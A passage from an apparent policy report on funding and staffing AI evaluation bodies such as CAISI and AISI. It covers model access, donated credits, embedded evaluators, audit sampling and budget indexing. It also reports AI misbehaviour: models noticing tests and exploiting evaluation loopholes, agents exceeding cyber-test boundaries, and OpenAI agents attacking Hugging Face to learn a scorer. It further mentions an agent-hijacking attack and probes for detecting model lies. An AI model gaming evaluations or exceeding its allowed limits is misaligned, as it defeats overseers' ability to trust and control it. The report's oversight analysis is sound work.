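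Stein and colleagues suggest handling sudden increases in work with a pool of approved experts from universities and companies, with contracts agreed in advance. They also warn that many outside auditors whom public bodies appoint in other industries have conflicts of interest, for example because they also do consulting work. In AI, the people who know most about a model's weaknesses often work for its developer, used to work there or would like to.

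CAISI's technical staff must file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and again every year. Ethics officials can use it to identify evaluators who hold shares in a developer and keep them away from that company's models. Because there are so few frontier developers, this can exclude a new recruit from much of the center's work. The disclosure also cannot show whether someone on a two-year tour hopes to work for the company whose model they are testing. A waiting period before taking such a job would reduce the temptation to favor the company, but it would make the tour less attractive to the people Kratsios wants to recruit.

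Fellowships raise a similar problem because of who funds them. The EPIC Act, a bill before Congress, would create a non-profit NIST Foundation to accept money from companies, philanthropies and others. IFP wants the foundation to pay for large fellowship programmes and partnerships, while appropriations continue to fund CAISI's core work. The foundation could offer fellows more flexible terms than the civil service does and act faster than Congress.

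But if AI developers were among the donors, they would be helping to pay the people who test their models, and they could threaten to stop giving after an unwelcome result. Pooling the donations and giving donors no say in who becomes a fellow would reduce that influence without removing it. Refusing developers' money would be safer, although philanthropies can also have ties to AI companies, and having fewer donors would leave the fellowships more exposed if one withdrew.

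## Access to frontier models

An evaluation body with enough money and staff can still be unable to test a model, because the developer controls access. Access includes much more than permission to send the model questions, and an evaluation body can buy only some of it.

### What access consists of

| Type of access | What an evaluator can do with it | How a public body gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to a released model | Test what an ordinary customer could do | Pays the list price, within the developer's limits on speed |
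| Published weights | Remove safeguards, examine internals, test in private | Downloads them and rents hardware |
| A version with fewer safeguards | Measure skills that refusals would hide | Developer's consent |
| Activations of a private model | Look for signs of lying or tampering | Developer's consent |
| Full chain of thought | Check how the model reached an answer | Developer's consent |
| Logs, training records, staff interviews | Investigate an incident or check a company's promises | Developer's consent |
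| Time before release | Find faults before customers have the model | Developer's consent |

Activations are the numbers a model computes between input and output. The chain of thought is the text a model writes to work through a problem before answering. The EU AI Office may be able to use its legal powers to obtain some of the items that otherwise need consent.

Access to activations and chains of thought has become more valuable because a model's behaviour in a test is now a weaker guide to its behaviour in real use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. An evaluator who sees only the answers can pay for thousands more without learning whether the model behaved well because it had noticed the test.

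Evaluators can answer some questions only with access to a company's documents and staff. When METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic, the company supplied internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees.

AISI and CAISI get access to OpenAI's models through voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for its user. CAISI studied the product before release and attacked it afterwards. It found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker, but when it combined them with a method of hijacking AI agents, the attack worked about half the time.

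AISI had more extensive access. TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that OpenAI gave it internal policy documents, prototypes, model versions with some safeguards lifted, and monitoring models whose chain of thought AISI could read. The two teams met weekly, and AISI's work led to more than a dozen vulnerability reports.

It is unclear whether either body pays for this access, and neither government appears to have published the financial terms. OpenAI compensates private assessors with funding or subsidised computing, regardless of what they find, according to a summary of its policy by the marketing firm Stan Ventures. It would be a little odd for OpenAI to pay private testers and charge public ones for the same kind of work, so the public bodies probably get at least their pre-release access free.

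### What access costs the evaluator

Free access can still be expensive to use. Tests in a classified setting require an approved room, computers cut off from ordinary networks, and staff with security clearances. If a clearance takes six months, a recruit on a two-year tour can't do classified testing for a quarter of that time.

Model versions with fewer safeguards also need containment. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two of its outside testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of a cyber test. It attributed the incidents to both the test configurations and the models' growing abilities. A body that runs such tests has to pay for isolated networks and for people to watch what the agents do.

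Each developer's models may also need their own scaffold. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 performed better on long simulated attacks when the scaffold condensed the older part of the agent's history. A body that tests five developers' models may have to adapt its scaffold five times, and it pays most of that cost even if it runs few tests.

Short testing windows raise costs because the body needs enough staff and computing for its busiest weeks. AISI's 71 short cyber tasks, run five times each with up to 50 million tokens per run, could use almost 18 billion tokens. To finish in ten days, AISI would have to process about 20,000 tokens a second nonstop. Many runs end early, so actual use would be lower. But developers limit how fast a customer can use a model, so a body that could afford all those tokens could still run out of time.

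### Trading access for data and compute

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured when a body that cannot get deeper access can make up for it with more testing.

Goyal and colleagues simulated audits with a probe, a small neural network that learns to do the audit from examples with known answers. They varied access from the model's final output, through its numerical scores, to the activations of its hidden layers, the stages of computation between input and output. They measured data as the number of queries or transcripts, and compute as the number of parameters, or adjustable values, in the probe. They ran every combination of access, data and compute 64 times with different random settings, then drew curves through the combinations that worked equally well. If a curve connects a combination with more access and less data to one with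 less access and more data, an auditor can substitute access for data or data for access.

| Audit task | Models audited | Queries or transcripts | Parameters in the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect whether a developer reported the model's answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 | 500 to 100,000 |
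| Detect whether a language model's reply is a lie | 4 models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

In the fairness task, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. With moderately large probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. An auditor can calculate both averages from the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough outputs.

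Extra data could not replace access in the manipulation task. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Probes that saw only the model's final prediction stayed at about 0.5 however much data or compute they had. On average, access to the model's raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC, the last hidden layer added 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. More queries helped up to about 100 per model. Larger probes rarely did better than smaller ones, except for the very smallest.

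Lie detection came out in between. Access to the hidden layer closest to the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts added 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them. The extra transcripts nearly made up for the lack of access, since detection reached 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, compared with 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. Combining 3,000 transcripts with hidden-layer access raised it to 0.98. With all the transcripts, using a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

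The trade-off between data and access also depended on the model. With only the text of the replies, probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model. Full access raised the Mistral score by 0.21, but more data could also make up for the layers the probes couldn't access.

These high scores did not carry over well to new kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues trained the probes on models instructed to deceive, then tested them on other cases, such as a model that denies knowing something because the user has stated a harmful purpose. With all the data and access, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. More transcripts often lowered the score on new kinds of lie, probably because the probes had overfitted to the kind used in training. For one new kind, more access also lowered the score.

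A body short of money can check a model for bias with ordinary queries and negotiate for deeper access only where the task requires it. For lie detection, it could ask for access to one hidden layer and let the developer keep the rest private. If it suspects that a developer is faking answers, buying more of them will not help.

The study is not a reason to spend less on agent runs, however. Goyal and colleagues varied compute by changing the size of a detector that an ordinary laptop could train, whereas the expensive computing in agent tests comes from running the audited model for millions of tokens. At the Opus 4.8 prices used earlier, generating their data (3,000 questions of 300 tokens, with 200-token replies) would cost about $20, but finding out which replies were lies would cost far more.

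Real audits may also go worse than the study's main charts suggest, because the charts show the best of the 64 attempts, and a real auditor, who does not have the answers, could not tell which attempt was best. But Goyal and colleagues point out that better methods might get more out of the same resources. They did not study agents, versions without safeguards or time before release.

### The Hugging Face investigation

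After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let outsiders investigate. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices and answered seven questions agreed in advance.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation could cover. The terms excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation and add that the researchers could not query the main model involved.

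The access was generous in other ways. OpenAI supplied more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought. The first visit was planned for two days. After the researchers pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more complete data. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had used a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

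OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed the researchers to publish 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while their private report had more than 100. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted.

METR also admitted that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their judgement calls, although they stood by their conclusions. A public body that relies on voluntary access has the same reason to be tactful.

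METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free usage credits, largely because three people had over a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, and had AI agents do much of the analysis. Paying all three full-time for the four weeks from their first visit to publication would have cost about $81,000 at IFP's rate of $350,000 a year each. The credits were worth about five times that, or 4% of a year's appropriation for CAISI. A fuller inquiry would cost more, since METR expects an investigation that also looks for root causes to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

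### Credits that hide a shrinking budget

Those credits were in-kind support, meaning model access, usage credits or staff time that a developer gives instead of money. Such support lets a body do more, but it can hide how much of its own capacity the body has lost.

In the earlier worked example, the budget stays at $10 million while compute costs grow 1.5-fold a year. After three years the original programme costs $16.8 million. If developers cover the missing $6.8 million in credits, the body still completes every test, and a legislator who counts the tests will see no reason to raise its budget. But the body's own budget now covers only 59% of the programme. If the developers stop giving, it loses the other 41% at once, probably in the middle of a financial year. Publishing the list value of all in-kind support alongside the budget would show how much of the programme depends on developers.

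Britain has accepted an unusually large gift of model credits. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million in credits for the government's biosecurity programme, according to Eastern Eye. That could exceed the programme's cash funding, which includes £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures. It could also come close to the £240 million that DSIT planned to give AISI over four years. The same package separately includes an extra £120 million for AISI.

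TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* notes that the recipients must spend the credits on the two companies' models. They cannot use the credits to hire a biologist or to run a Chinese model for comparison. If the companies' list prices include a profit, the credits also cost them less than £200 million to provide. Staff will build their methods and software around the donors' models, and when the credits run out the government will have to pay list prices, rebuild the work around another supplier, or stop.

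For research on vaccines or disease surveillance, this is a familiar problem of relying on one supplier, but it is more serious for oversight. The government wants the lab to identify risks that may arise from more powerful AI, which could include risks from the donors' models. The lab's staff would then depend on two companies for their main tool while judging those companies' products. The staff could worry about next year's credits even if neither company made a threat.

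A good reply to this objection is that the developers create the risk and earn the revenue, so taxpayers should not have to buy tokens from a company at list price to find out whether its product is dangerous. Refusing free access would also reduce testing, at least until someone provided the money to buy that access.

Developers should bear the cost of access, but they don't also have to decide how much to give and when to stop. A legal duty to supply a stated amount of access would take away that choice and leave the cost with them. Until such a duty exists, credits are safest for extra tests that an oversight body could drop and still do its main job.

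### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised similar access that month. This much deeper access would let evaluators observe a model during training, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that bank examiners work for the regulator.

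Anthropic's first choice was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year from each, or 20 times CAISI's appropriation. Anthropic pays Accenture directly but believes the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term.

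On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess and take no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture has trouble meeting the first condition because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out.

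METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it planned to use its own funding for its work at Anthropic. AFP reports that critics, including former White House adviser David Sacks, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Avoiding payment removes one conflict of interest, but personal ties remain in such a small field.

The developers choose their evaluators, and at first they also wanted to control what the evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which relied on unnamed sources, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control as of 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over whole reports. Around the same time, OpenAI fired three employees for mishandling sensitive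 information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

Anthropic's terms for METR, announced on 15 October, were better than early reports suggested. Six METR employees got office space, company hardware and nearly the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture as off limits. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR can publicly object to redactions. Newer partners get weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

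OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce has six weeks to review the company's alignment tests. Goodfire's researchers analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI supplies the computing for at least Apollo's and Transluce's tests.

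In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal chat and can talk to only some of its staff. None of them is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. His criticism seems fair on the published terms. Short, narrow projects may be a sensible way to start, but a company could also choose not to go beyond them.

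All of these evaluators are private, and AISI and CAISI have no evident right to the evidence the evaluators see. Public bodies could ask for the same access but would struggle to staff it. According to Reuters, the developers have discussed barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Under such a rule, placing six people at each of five developers would require 30 people, and CAISI's whole appropriation pays for about 28.

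## What an underfunded overseer stops doing

An evaluation body whose costs outgrow its budget can drop a lot of work before anyone outside notices. It can test fewer models, or only the main version of each. It can run each task once instead of five times, end runs sooner, stop testing a subject such as chemistry, stop retesting models after release, or accept a developer's own results instead of repeating some of the tests.

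Most of these cuts do not show up in a count of completed evaluations. AISI's 71 short cyber tasks, for example, could cost up to $99,000 per model with five runs of each task and a limit of 50 million tokens per run. With one run of each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, they would cost about $1,000 at most. A body that made this change could still truthfully report testing the model on all 71 tasks.

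### Signs of lost capacity at the AI bodies

The clearest change at CAISI is that it has stopped publishing its research, possibly for reasons unrelated to money. Congress started asking about this in August 2026, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, which did not attribute the halt to the budget. Outsiders relied mainly on the published reports to see how thoroughly CAISI tests, so any loss of capacity will now be harder to spot.

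NIST forecast four published reports in fiscal 2027 without the requested increase, instead of eight with it. This is close to an official statement of what less money would mean, but NIST was asking for money, and the forecast does not show CAISI's output falling.

Outside help is also not necessarily a sign that an overseer can no longer do the work itself. Scale AI, not CAISI, ran the models on the DualChem chemistry test, but FedScoop dates their partnership to February 2025, and even a well-funded body might want a company's help to build a private test. It would be a sign of lost capacity if CAISI had once run such tests itself and then stopped.

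It is reasonable to infer from rising costs that an underfunded overseer will run fewer repeats, set lower token limits, cover less and follow up less. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, studied audits of whether AI systems stay reliable when conditions change. They point out that thorough testing needs so much computing, time and infrastructure that auditors may do less of it and end up with weaker evidence. They also warn that results go out of date when a developer changes a model or people use it differently, so a body that stops retesting relies on increasingly old evidence. Their study covers AI audits in general and did not measure what any public body had cut.

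An evaluation body could make such cuts visible by publishing with each evaluation the number of runs per task, the token limit, the versions tested, the date of the last retest, and the share of results that came from the developer.

### The chance of finding a fault

Suppose a fraction $q$ of items is faulty and a body checks $n$ of them at random. An item might be a model version, a safeguard, an agent run or a piece of a company's internal work. Each check has a probability of $1-q$ of landing on a sound item, so the chance of finding at least one fault is

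$$1-(1-q)^n$$

| Share of items that are faulty | 17 checks | 8 checks | 4 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 99% | 90% | 68% |
| 5% | 58% | 34% | 19% |
| 1% | 16% | 8% | 4% |

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, used this calculation to plan a new kind of audit. Outside auditors would question a developer's staff about research work that AI had largely done, to find out whether anyone responsible understood it. If the staff failed to understand a quarter of the work, 17 audits would give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At a failure rate of 5%, the same chance would require 90 audits.

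Cutting the number of checks from 17 to 8 reduces the chance of finding a fault proportionally more when faults are rare. When a quarter of the items are faulty, the body keeps about nine-tenths of its original chance, because 17 checks would usually have found several faults. It loses about two-fifths of its chance when 5% of items are faulty, and about half at 1%. When faults are very rare, the chance of finding one is roughly $n \times q$, where $n$ is the number of checks and $q$ is the share of items that are faulty, so it falls almost in proportion to the number of checks cut.

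Rising costs can have the same effect as a budget cut. In the earlier example, a flat budget covers 59% of the original programme after three years if compute costs grow 1.5-fold a year, and 13% if they triple each year. A body that began with 17 checks could then run about 10 in the first case and 2 in the second. If 5% of items are faulty, its chance of finding a fault would fall from 58% to 40% in the first case and 10% in the second.

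The formula also assumes that a check always recognises a fault. If it does so only with probability $s$, $q$ becomes $q \times s$. With a quarter of the items faulty, a body that halves its checks and also lowers its token limit, so that each check catches only half of the faults it should, reduces its chance of finding a fault from 99% to 66%. Faults may also cluster. If all the versions of one model share a weakness, testing a second version adds little, and 17 checks may be no more informative than a much smaller number of independent ones.

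### More to check with the same number of checks

The formula does not include the total number of items, so if a fixed share of them is faulty, 17 random checks work about as well on 10,000 items as on 1,000. But if the number of items grows and the number of serious faults does not, each fault becomes harder to find.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, worked this out for AI-written documents in which a reviewer checks only some of the claims. If a document has $N$ claims, of which $f$ are false, the chance that $n$ random checks miss all the false ones is

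$$\frac{\binom{N-f}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

A reviewer who checks five claims in a document with two false ones misses both 22% of the time if the document has 10 claims and 88% of the time if it has 80. Bańka and Chudziak confirmed the pattern by building documents from a public set of fact-checked claims and simulating 20 reviews of each.

A clean result should also reassure the reviewer less when a document contains more claims but the number of checks stays the same. If half of all documents are reliable, the chance that a document is reliable after passing five checks is 82% with 10 claims but only 53% with 80, which is little better than not checking at all. To stay at least 80% sure, the reviewer would have to check 5 claims out of 10, but 40 out of 80. If the number of false claims grows in proportion to the document's length, confidence falls much less, from 82% to 76%.

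These experiments assumed that the reviewer never misjudges a claim and that all claims matter equally. Neither assumption holds for AI testing, but the basic problem is the same. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply 22 new models above the EU's compute threshold in 2025 and 48 in 2028. If one of each year's new models had a dangerous flaw and an overseer could thoroughly test eight a year, chosen at random, its chance of testing the flawed one would fall from 36% to 17%.

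Something similar may already be happening in AI development. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line. Cleaner code could explain part of the drop, but reviewers were also spreading their attention over more code.

### The American tax agency after 2010

No AI evaluation body has existed long enough to show the effects of a decade of tight budgets, but the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has. Its fiscal 2021 budget was $11.9 billion, a little over $200 million (about 2%) less in cash terms than in fiscal 2010, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. IRS officials put the loss at 22% after accounting for inflation and pay rises, as GAO reported in *Tax Compliance* (2022).

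The Congressional Budget Office traced the effects of IRS budget cuts in *Trends in the Internal Revenue Service’s Funding and Enforcement* (2020). Between 2010 and 2018, the IRS's total funding fell by 20% in real terms and its enforcement account by 29%. The agency froze hiring in 2011, offered early retirement in 2012, and lost about 15,000 enforcement staff, or 31%. The number of audits fell by about 40%, even though taxpayers filed 5% more returns.

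Audits therefore fell by more than either money or staff. That left about 15% more staff per audit, although some of these people collected debts instead of auditing. GAO found that the average audit took 6.5 hours in 2021, up from 5.0 in 2010. The average more than doubled for people with incomes of $200,000 or more. IRS officials blamed the increase partly on staff departures, because an auditor who takes over a case has to go through the work again. They also cited changes in tax law and interruptions such as a government shutdown and the pandemic.

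GAO's figures show which individual audits declined most.

| Taxpayer's income | Audited for 2010 | Audited for 2019 | Fall in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $25,000 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 61% |
| $100,000 to $200,000 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 81% |
| $200,000 to $500,000 | 2.3% | 0.2% | 92% |
| $1 million to $5 million | 8.2% | 1.0% | 87% |
| $5 million to $10 million | 13.5% | 1.4% | 90% |
| $10 million or more | 21.2% | 3.9% | 81% |
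| Claimants of the earned income tax credit, at any income | 1.8% | 0.8% | 58% |

The table overstates the falls because the IRS was still choosing 2019 returns to audit when GAO collected the data. CBO avoided this problem by counting the audits the IRS finished each year. It found the same pattern up to 2018, with a fall of 63% for incomes over $1 million and 45% for those under $200,000. The audit rate for companies with at least $20 billion in assets fell from almost 100% to about 50%.

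Complex audits generally fell the most, and the number of staff who did them fell fastest. The IRS had 35% fewer revenue agents, who examine complicated returns in person, and 48% fewer revenue officers, who pursue difficult debts. Audits of people who claim the earned income tax credit, a payment to low-paid workers, held up better because the IRS does them mostly by post and automates much of the work. TRAC calculated in *IRS Audits Poorest Families at Five Times the Rate for Everyone Else* that in fiscal 2021 the IRS audited 13 of every 1,000 low-income workers who claimed the credit, compared with 2.6 of every 1,000 other taxpayers.

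Follow-up suffered too. The IRS investigated fewer people who had failed to file a return, and unpaid tax debts grew.

Audit rates fell at every income level while the specialist staff shrank, which is hard to explain without the lost funding. Some of this might have happened even with a steady budget, because Congress gave the IRS new duties during the period. Officials who want more money also have a reason to blame the lost funding.

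### Whether a tighter budget improves targeting

A body that can afford fewer checks has a strong incentive to choose them well, and better selection could make up for losing half the budget. If good clues double the share of faulty items among those selected, from 5% to 10%, the detection formula gives 8 targeted checks a 57% chance of finding a fault, almost the same as 17 random ones.

The IRS did get better in some ways at choosing which returns to audit. The share of individual audits that found nothing to change generally fell between 2010 and 2021, and officials told GAO that when they do fewer audits, they tend to pick the returns most likely to be wrong. CBO found similar progress in a programme that compares returns with information from employers and others. The programme's staff fell by 40%, but better selection helped the remaining staff do more, and the share of returns they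 dealt with fell by slightly less, 36%.

According to GAO, the average extra tax that IRS auditors recommended for individuals rose from $5,900 in fiscal 2010 to $8,000 in 2019, without correcting for inflation, while the total fell from $8.1 billion to $4.9 billion. The increase in the average was much too small to make up for the lost audits. CBO cites a study of large public companies by Michelle Nessa and others, which found that the IRS may have concentrated on the most questionable cases as its resources shrank. The IRS still collected less from these companies.

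An overseer can also favour cases that are cheap to finish. Audits of people who claimed the earned income tax credit produced more recommended tax per hour than those of any broad income group except the very richest. But many of these people never answered the IRS's letters, and the IRS then closed their cases with extra tax due. GAO warned that nobody knows what the audits would have found if the taxpayers had received the letters and replied properly. An AI evaluator judged on results per dollar could come to favour question sets that software can mark over the long agent runs where a new danger is more likely to appear.

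A minimum audit rate can protect difficult work, but under a fixed budget the money has to come from other work. The Treasury told the IRS to audit at least 8% of people with incomes of $10 million or more. The audit rate for this group rose from 6.2% for tax year 2017 to 9.2% for 2018, while the rate for people earning $5 million to $10 million fell from 3.4% to 2.2%.

Targeting also depends on good clues. The IRS has decades of past audits and gets reports from employers and banks, while an evaluation body may be looking for a skill that no earlier model had. Bodkin and colleagues favour using warning signs to find rare failures, but would still choose some audits at random to track trends. Without a random sample, a body cannot tell whether faults are becoming more common or it is getting better at finding the obvious ones.

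### What carries over to AI

The closest parallel between the IRS and CAISI is the shortage of experts. Revenue agents and engineers who can draw out a new model's full capabilities both take a long time to replace, and colleagues lose time when they take over unfinished work. Departures might hurt CAISI more than they hurt the IRS, because CAISI's team is much smaller. If CAISI follows the IRS's pattern, it will stop the hardest investigations first and keep running routine automated tests the longest.

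The IRS audits a few hundred thousand of more than 150 million returns, but there are so few frontier developers that AISI and CAISI can try to test every leading model. With too little funding, they would probably at first test each model less thoroughly rather than test fewer models. If an agent does something dangerous in 5% of its attempts at a task, five runs have a 23% chance of showing it at least once and a single run has a 5% chance, but either would count as one evaluation.

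Tax audits also work partly by deterrence. CBO cites research that companies report paying a higher share of their income in tax when the overall audit rate rises. The comparison fits the EU AI Office better than AISI or CAISI, because the Office can fine developers and the other two cannot punish anyone. CBO also describes a study in which companies avoided tax more aggressively right after an audit, probably because they did not expect another one soon. A developer that knows nobody will retest its model after release could be similarly tempted to neglect its safeguards.

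The biggest difference between tax audits and AI evaluations is that audits pay for themselves. The IRS estimated that its audits brought in two to four times their budgeted cost between fiscal 2016 and 2020. CBO calculated that an extra $20 billion for enforcement over ten years would raise $61 billion, although under congressional budget rules a formal cost estimate would count only the spending. The IRS still lost a fifth of its real funding before Congress gave it a multi-year fund in 2022. An AI evaluation body will find it harder to argue for more money, because its tests bring in no revenue and the harm they prevent is hard to price.

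## Indexing and multi-year funds

A legislature can prevent some of these losses by deciding in advance how a body's budget will grow. It can index the budget, so that the amount changes automatically with a published measure such as prices, wages or industry revenue. It can also provide several years' money at once.

### How an indexing rule works

An indexing rule starts from a base sum and names an index, a date for the yearly adjustment and, usually, a floor and a cap on the change. If $B_t$ is the budget in year $t$ and $I_t$ the index, then

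$$B_t = B_{t-1} \times \min\left(1+c,\ \max\left(1+f,\ \frac{I_t}{I_{t-1}}\right)\right)$$

where $f$ is the smallest yearly change the rule allows and $c$ the largest. If $f$ is zero, the budget never falls in cash terms. If $c$ is 30%, any larger increase needs a vote.

The choice of index makes the biggest difference. Suppose a body starts with $20 million, the sum that H.R. 9363 would authorize for CAISI each year, and spends 60% on staff, 25% on computing and 15% on other expenses, as in the earlier example. After three years, the same programme would cost $33.7 million if compute costs grow 1.5-fold each year, and $151.8 million if they triple each year. The table assumes that consumer prices rise by 3% a year, that public-sector pay rises by 4% a year and, purely for illustration, that the AI industry's spending on computing doubles every year.

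| Budget follows | Budget after three years | Share affordable if compute costs grow 1.5-fold a year | Share affordable if they triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (flat) | $20.0m | 59% | 13% |
| Consumer prices | $21.9m | 65% | 14% |
| Public-sector pay | $22.5m | 67% | 15% |
| Measured cost of evaluations, one year late | $27.4m or $61.2m | 81% | 40% |
| Measured cost of evaluations, up to date | $33.7m or $151.8m | 100% | 100% |
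| Industry spending on computing | $160m | 475% | 105% |

Indexing the budget to consumer prices or public pay protects the body against ordinary inflation. If compute costs stayed flat, the programme would cost $21.8 million after three years, and a budget tied to either index would cover it. Neither index helps much when testing itself becomes more expensive.

An industry index could easily overshoot, because companies buy computing mainly to train models and serve customers, and their spending may grow much faster than the cost of testing. The index can also fall sharply. If it doubled twice and then halved, the budget would rise from $20 million to $80 million and then drop to $40 million, and the body would have to dismiss people it had just hired. A floor of zero on the annual adjustment would prevent the drop but keep the budget at $80 million.

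Indexing a budget to AI spending also requires a definition of which spending counts. A developer may rent computing from a cloud company that has already bought the chips, so adding up both companies' spending would count the same chips twice. Developers who preferred a weaker overseer could move spending into long leases or foreign subsidiaries that the definition left out.

### Measuring the cost of evaluations

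An evaluation-cost index would require running a standard set of tests on the leading models every year, with the same number of runs per task, and recording the tokens used, list prices, machine hire and staff hours. No government appears to publish such an index.

Even an accurate index lags behind costs, because nobody can measure this year's costs before the year begins. When compute costs grow 1.5-fold a year, a one-year delay leaves the body in the example able to afford 81% of its programme. When they triple each year, it can afford only 40%. Measuring costs every quarter would shorten the delay, though a legislature that adjusts the budget only once a year would lose some of the benefit.

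The evaluation body has the staff and model access to produce the index, but it would gain from a high result and could raise the index by choosing a wasteful scaffold or an unnecessarily high token limit. A national statistics office has no such interest and knows how to keep a measure consistent over time, but it probably lacks the engineers. The statistics office could set the method and publish the figure, while the evaluation body supplies records of its runs and an outside group repeats a sample of them. Running AISI's short cyber tasks on five models at the higher token limit would cost at most about $0.5 million, or 2.5% of a $20 million budget, and the evaluation body would need many of those runs anyway.

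Replacing outgrown tests is harder to account for in an index. Suppose the old set costs $100,000 to run on this year's models and a new set of longer tasks costs $300,000 on the same models. Statisticians who compile price indices normally treat such a difference as a change in what people buy, and link the two series so that the index does not jump. An index built this way would leave out the main reason an evaluation body's costs rise, so its budget would stay the same even though its bill had tripled.

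The alternative is to define the set by its purpose, for example as tasks long enough that the leading models complete only half of them. The index would then include the cost of moving to longer tasks, but someone would have to judge which tasks qualify. Because that judgement could add millions to the budget, a panel outside the evaluation body should probably make it.

The choice of models for the index matters just as much. An index based on the cheapest model with a given skill could fall by a factor of five each year. If the computing part of the example budget followed that index, the total would drop to $16.8 million after three years, while testing the newest models became more expensive.

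A mixed index would work better than any single measure. The staff share could follow public-sector pay, the computing share could follow measured evaluation costs, and the rest could follow prices. The inflation adjustment for American drug-review fees already combines pay and prices. With an up-to-date measure and a 30% cap on yearly budget growth, a mixed index would cover the example programme's full cost if compute costs grew 1.5-fold a year. If compute costs tripled each year, the budget would reach $43.9 million after three years, or 29% of the programme's cost, and legislators would have to decide whether to fund the rest.

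### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has had an indexed funding formula long enough to show how durable such a formula can be. Congress created the CFPB in 2010 to regulate loans, credit cards and other consumer finance. Its money comes from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, instead of yearly appropriations. Each quarter the CFPB's director decides how much is "reasonably necessary" for its work, and the Federal Reserve must transfer that amount, up to an annual ceiling.

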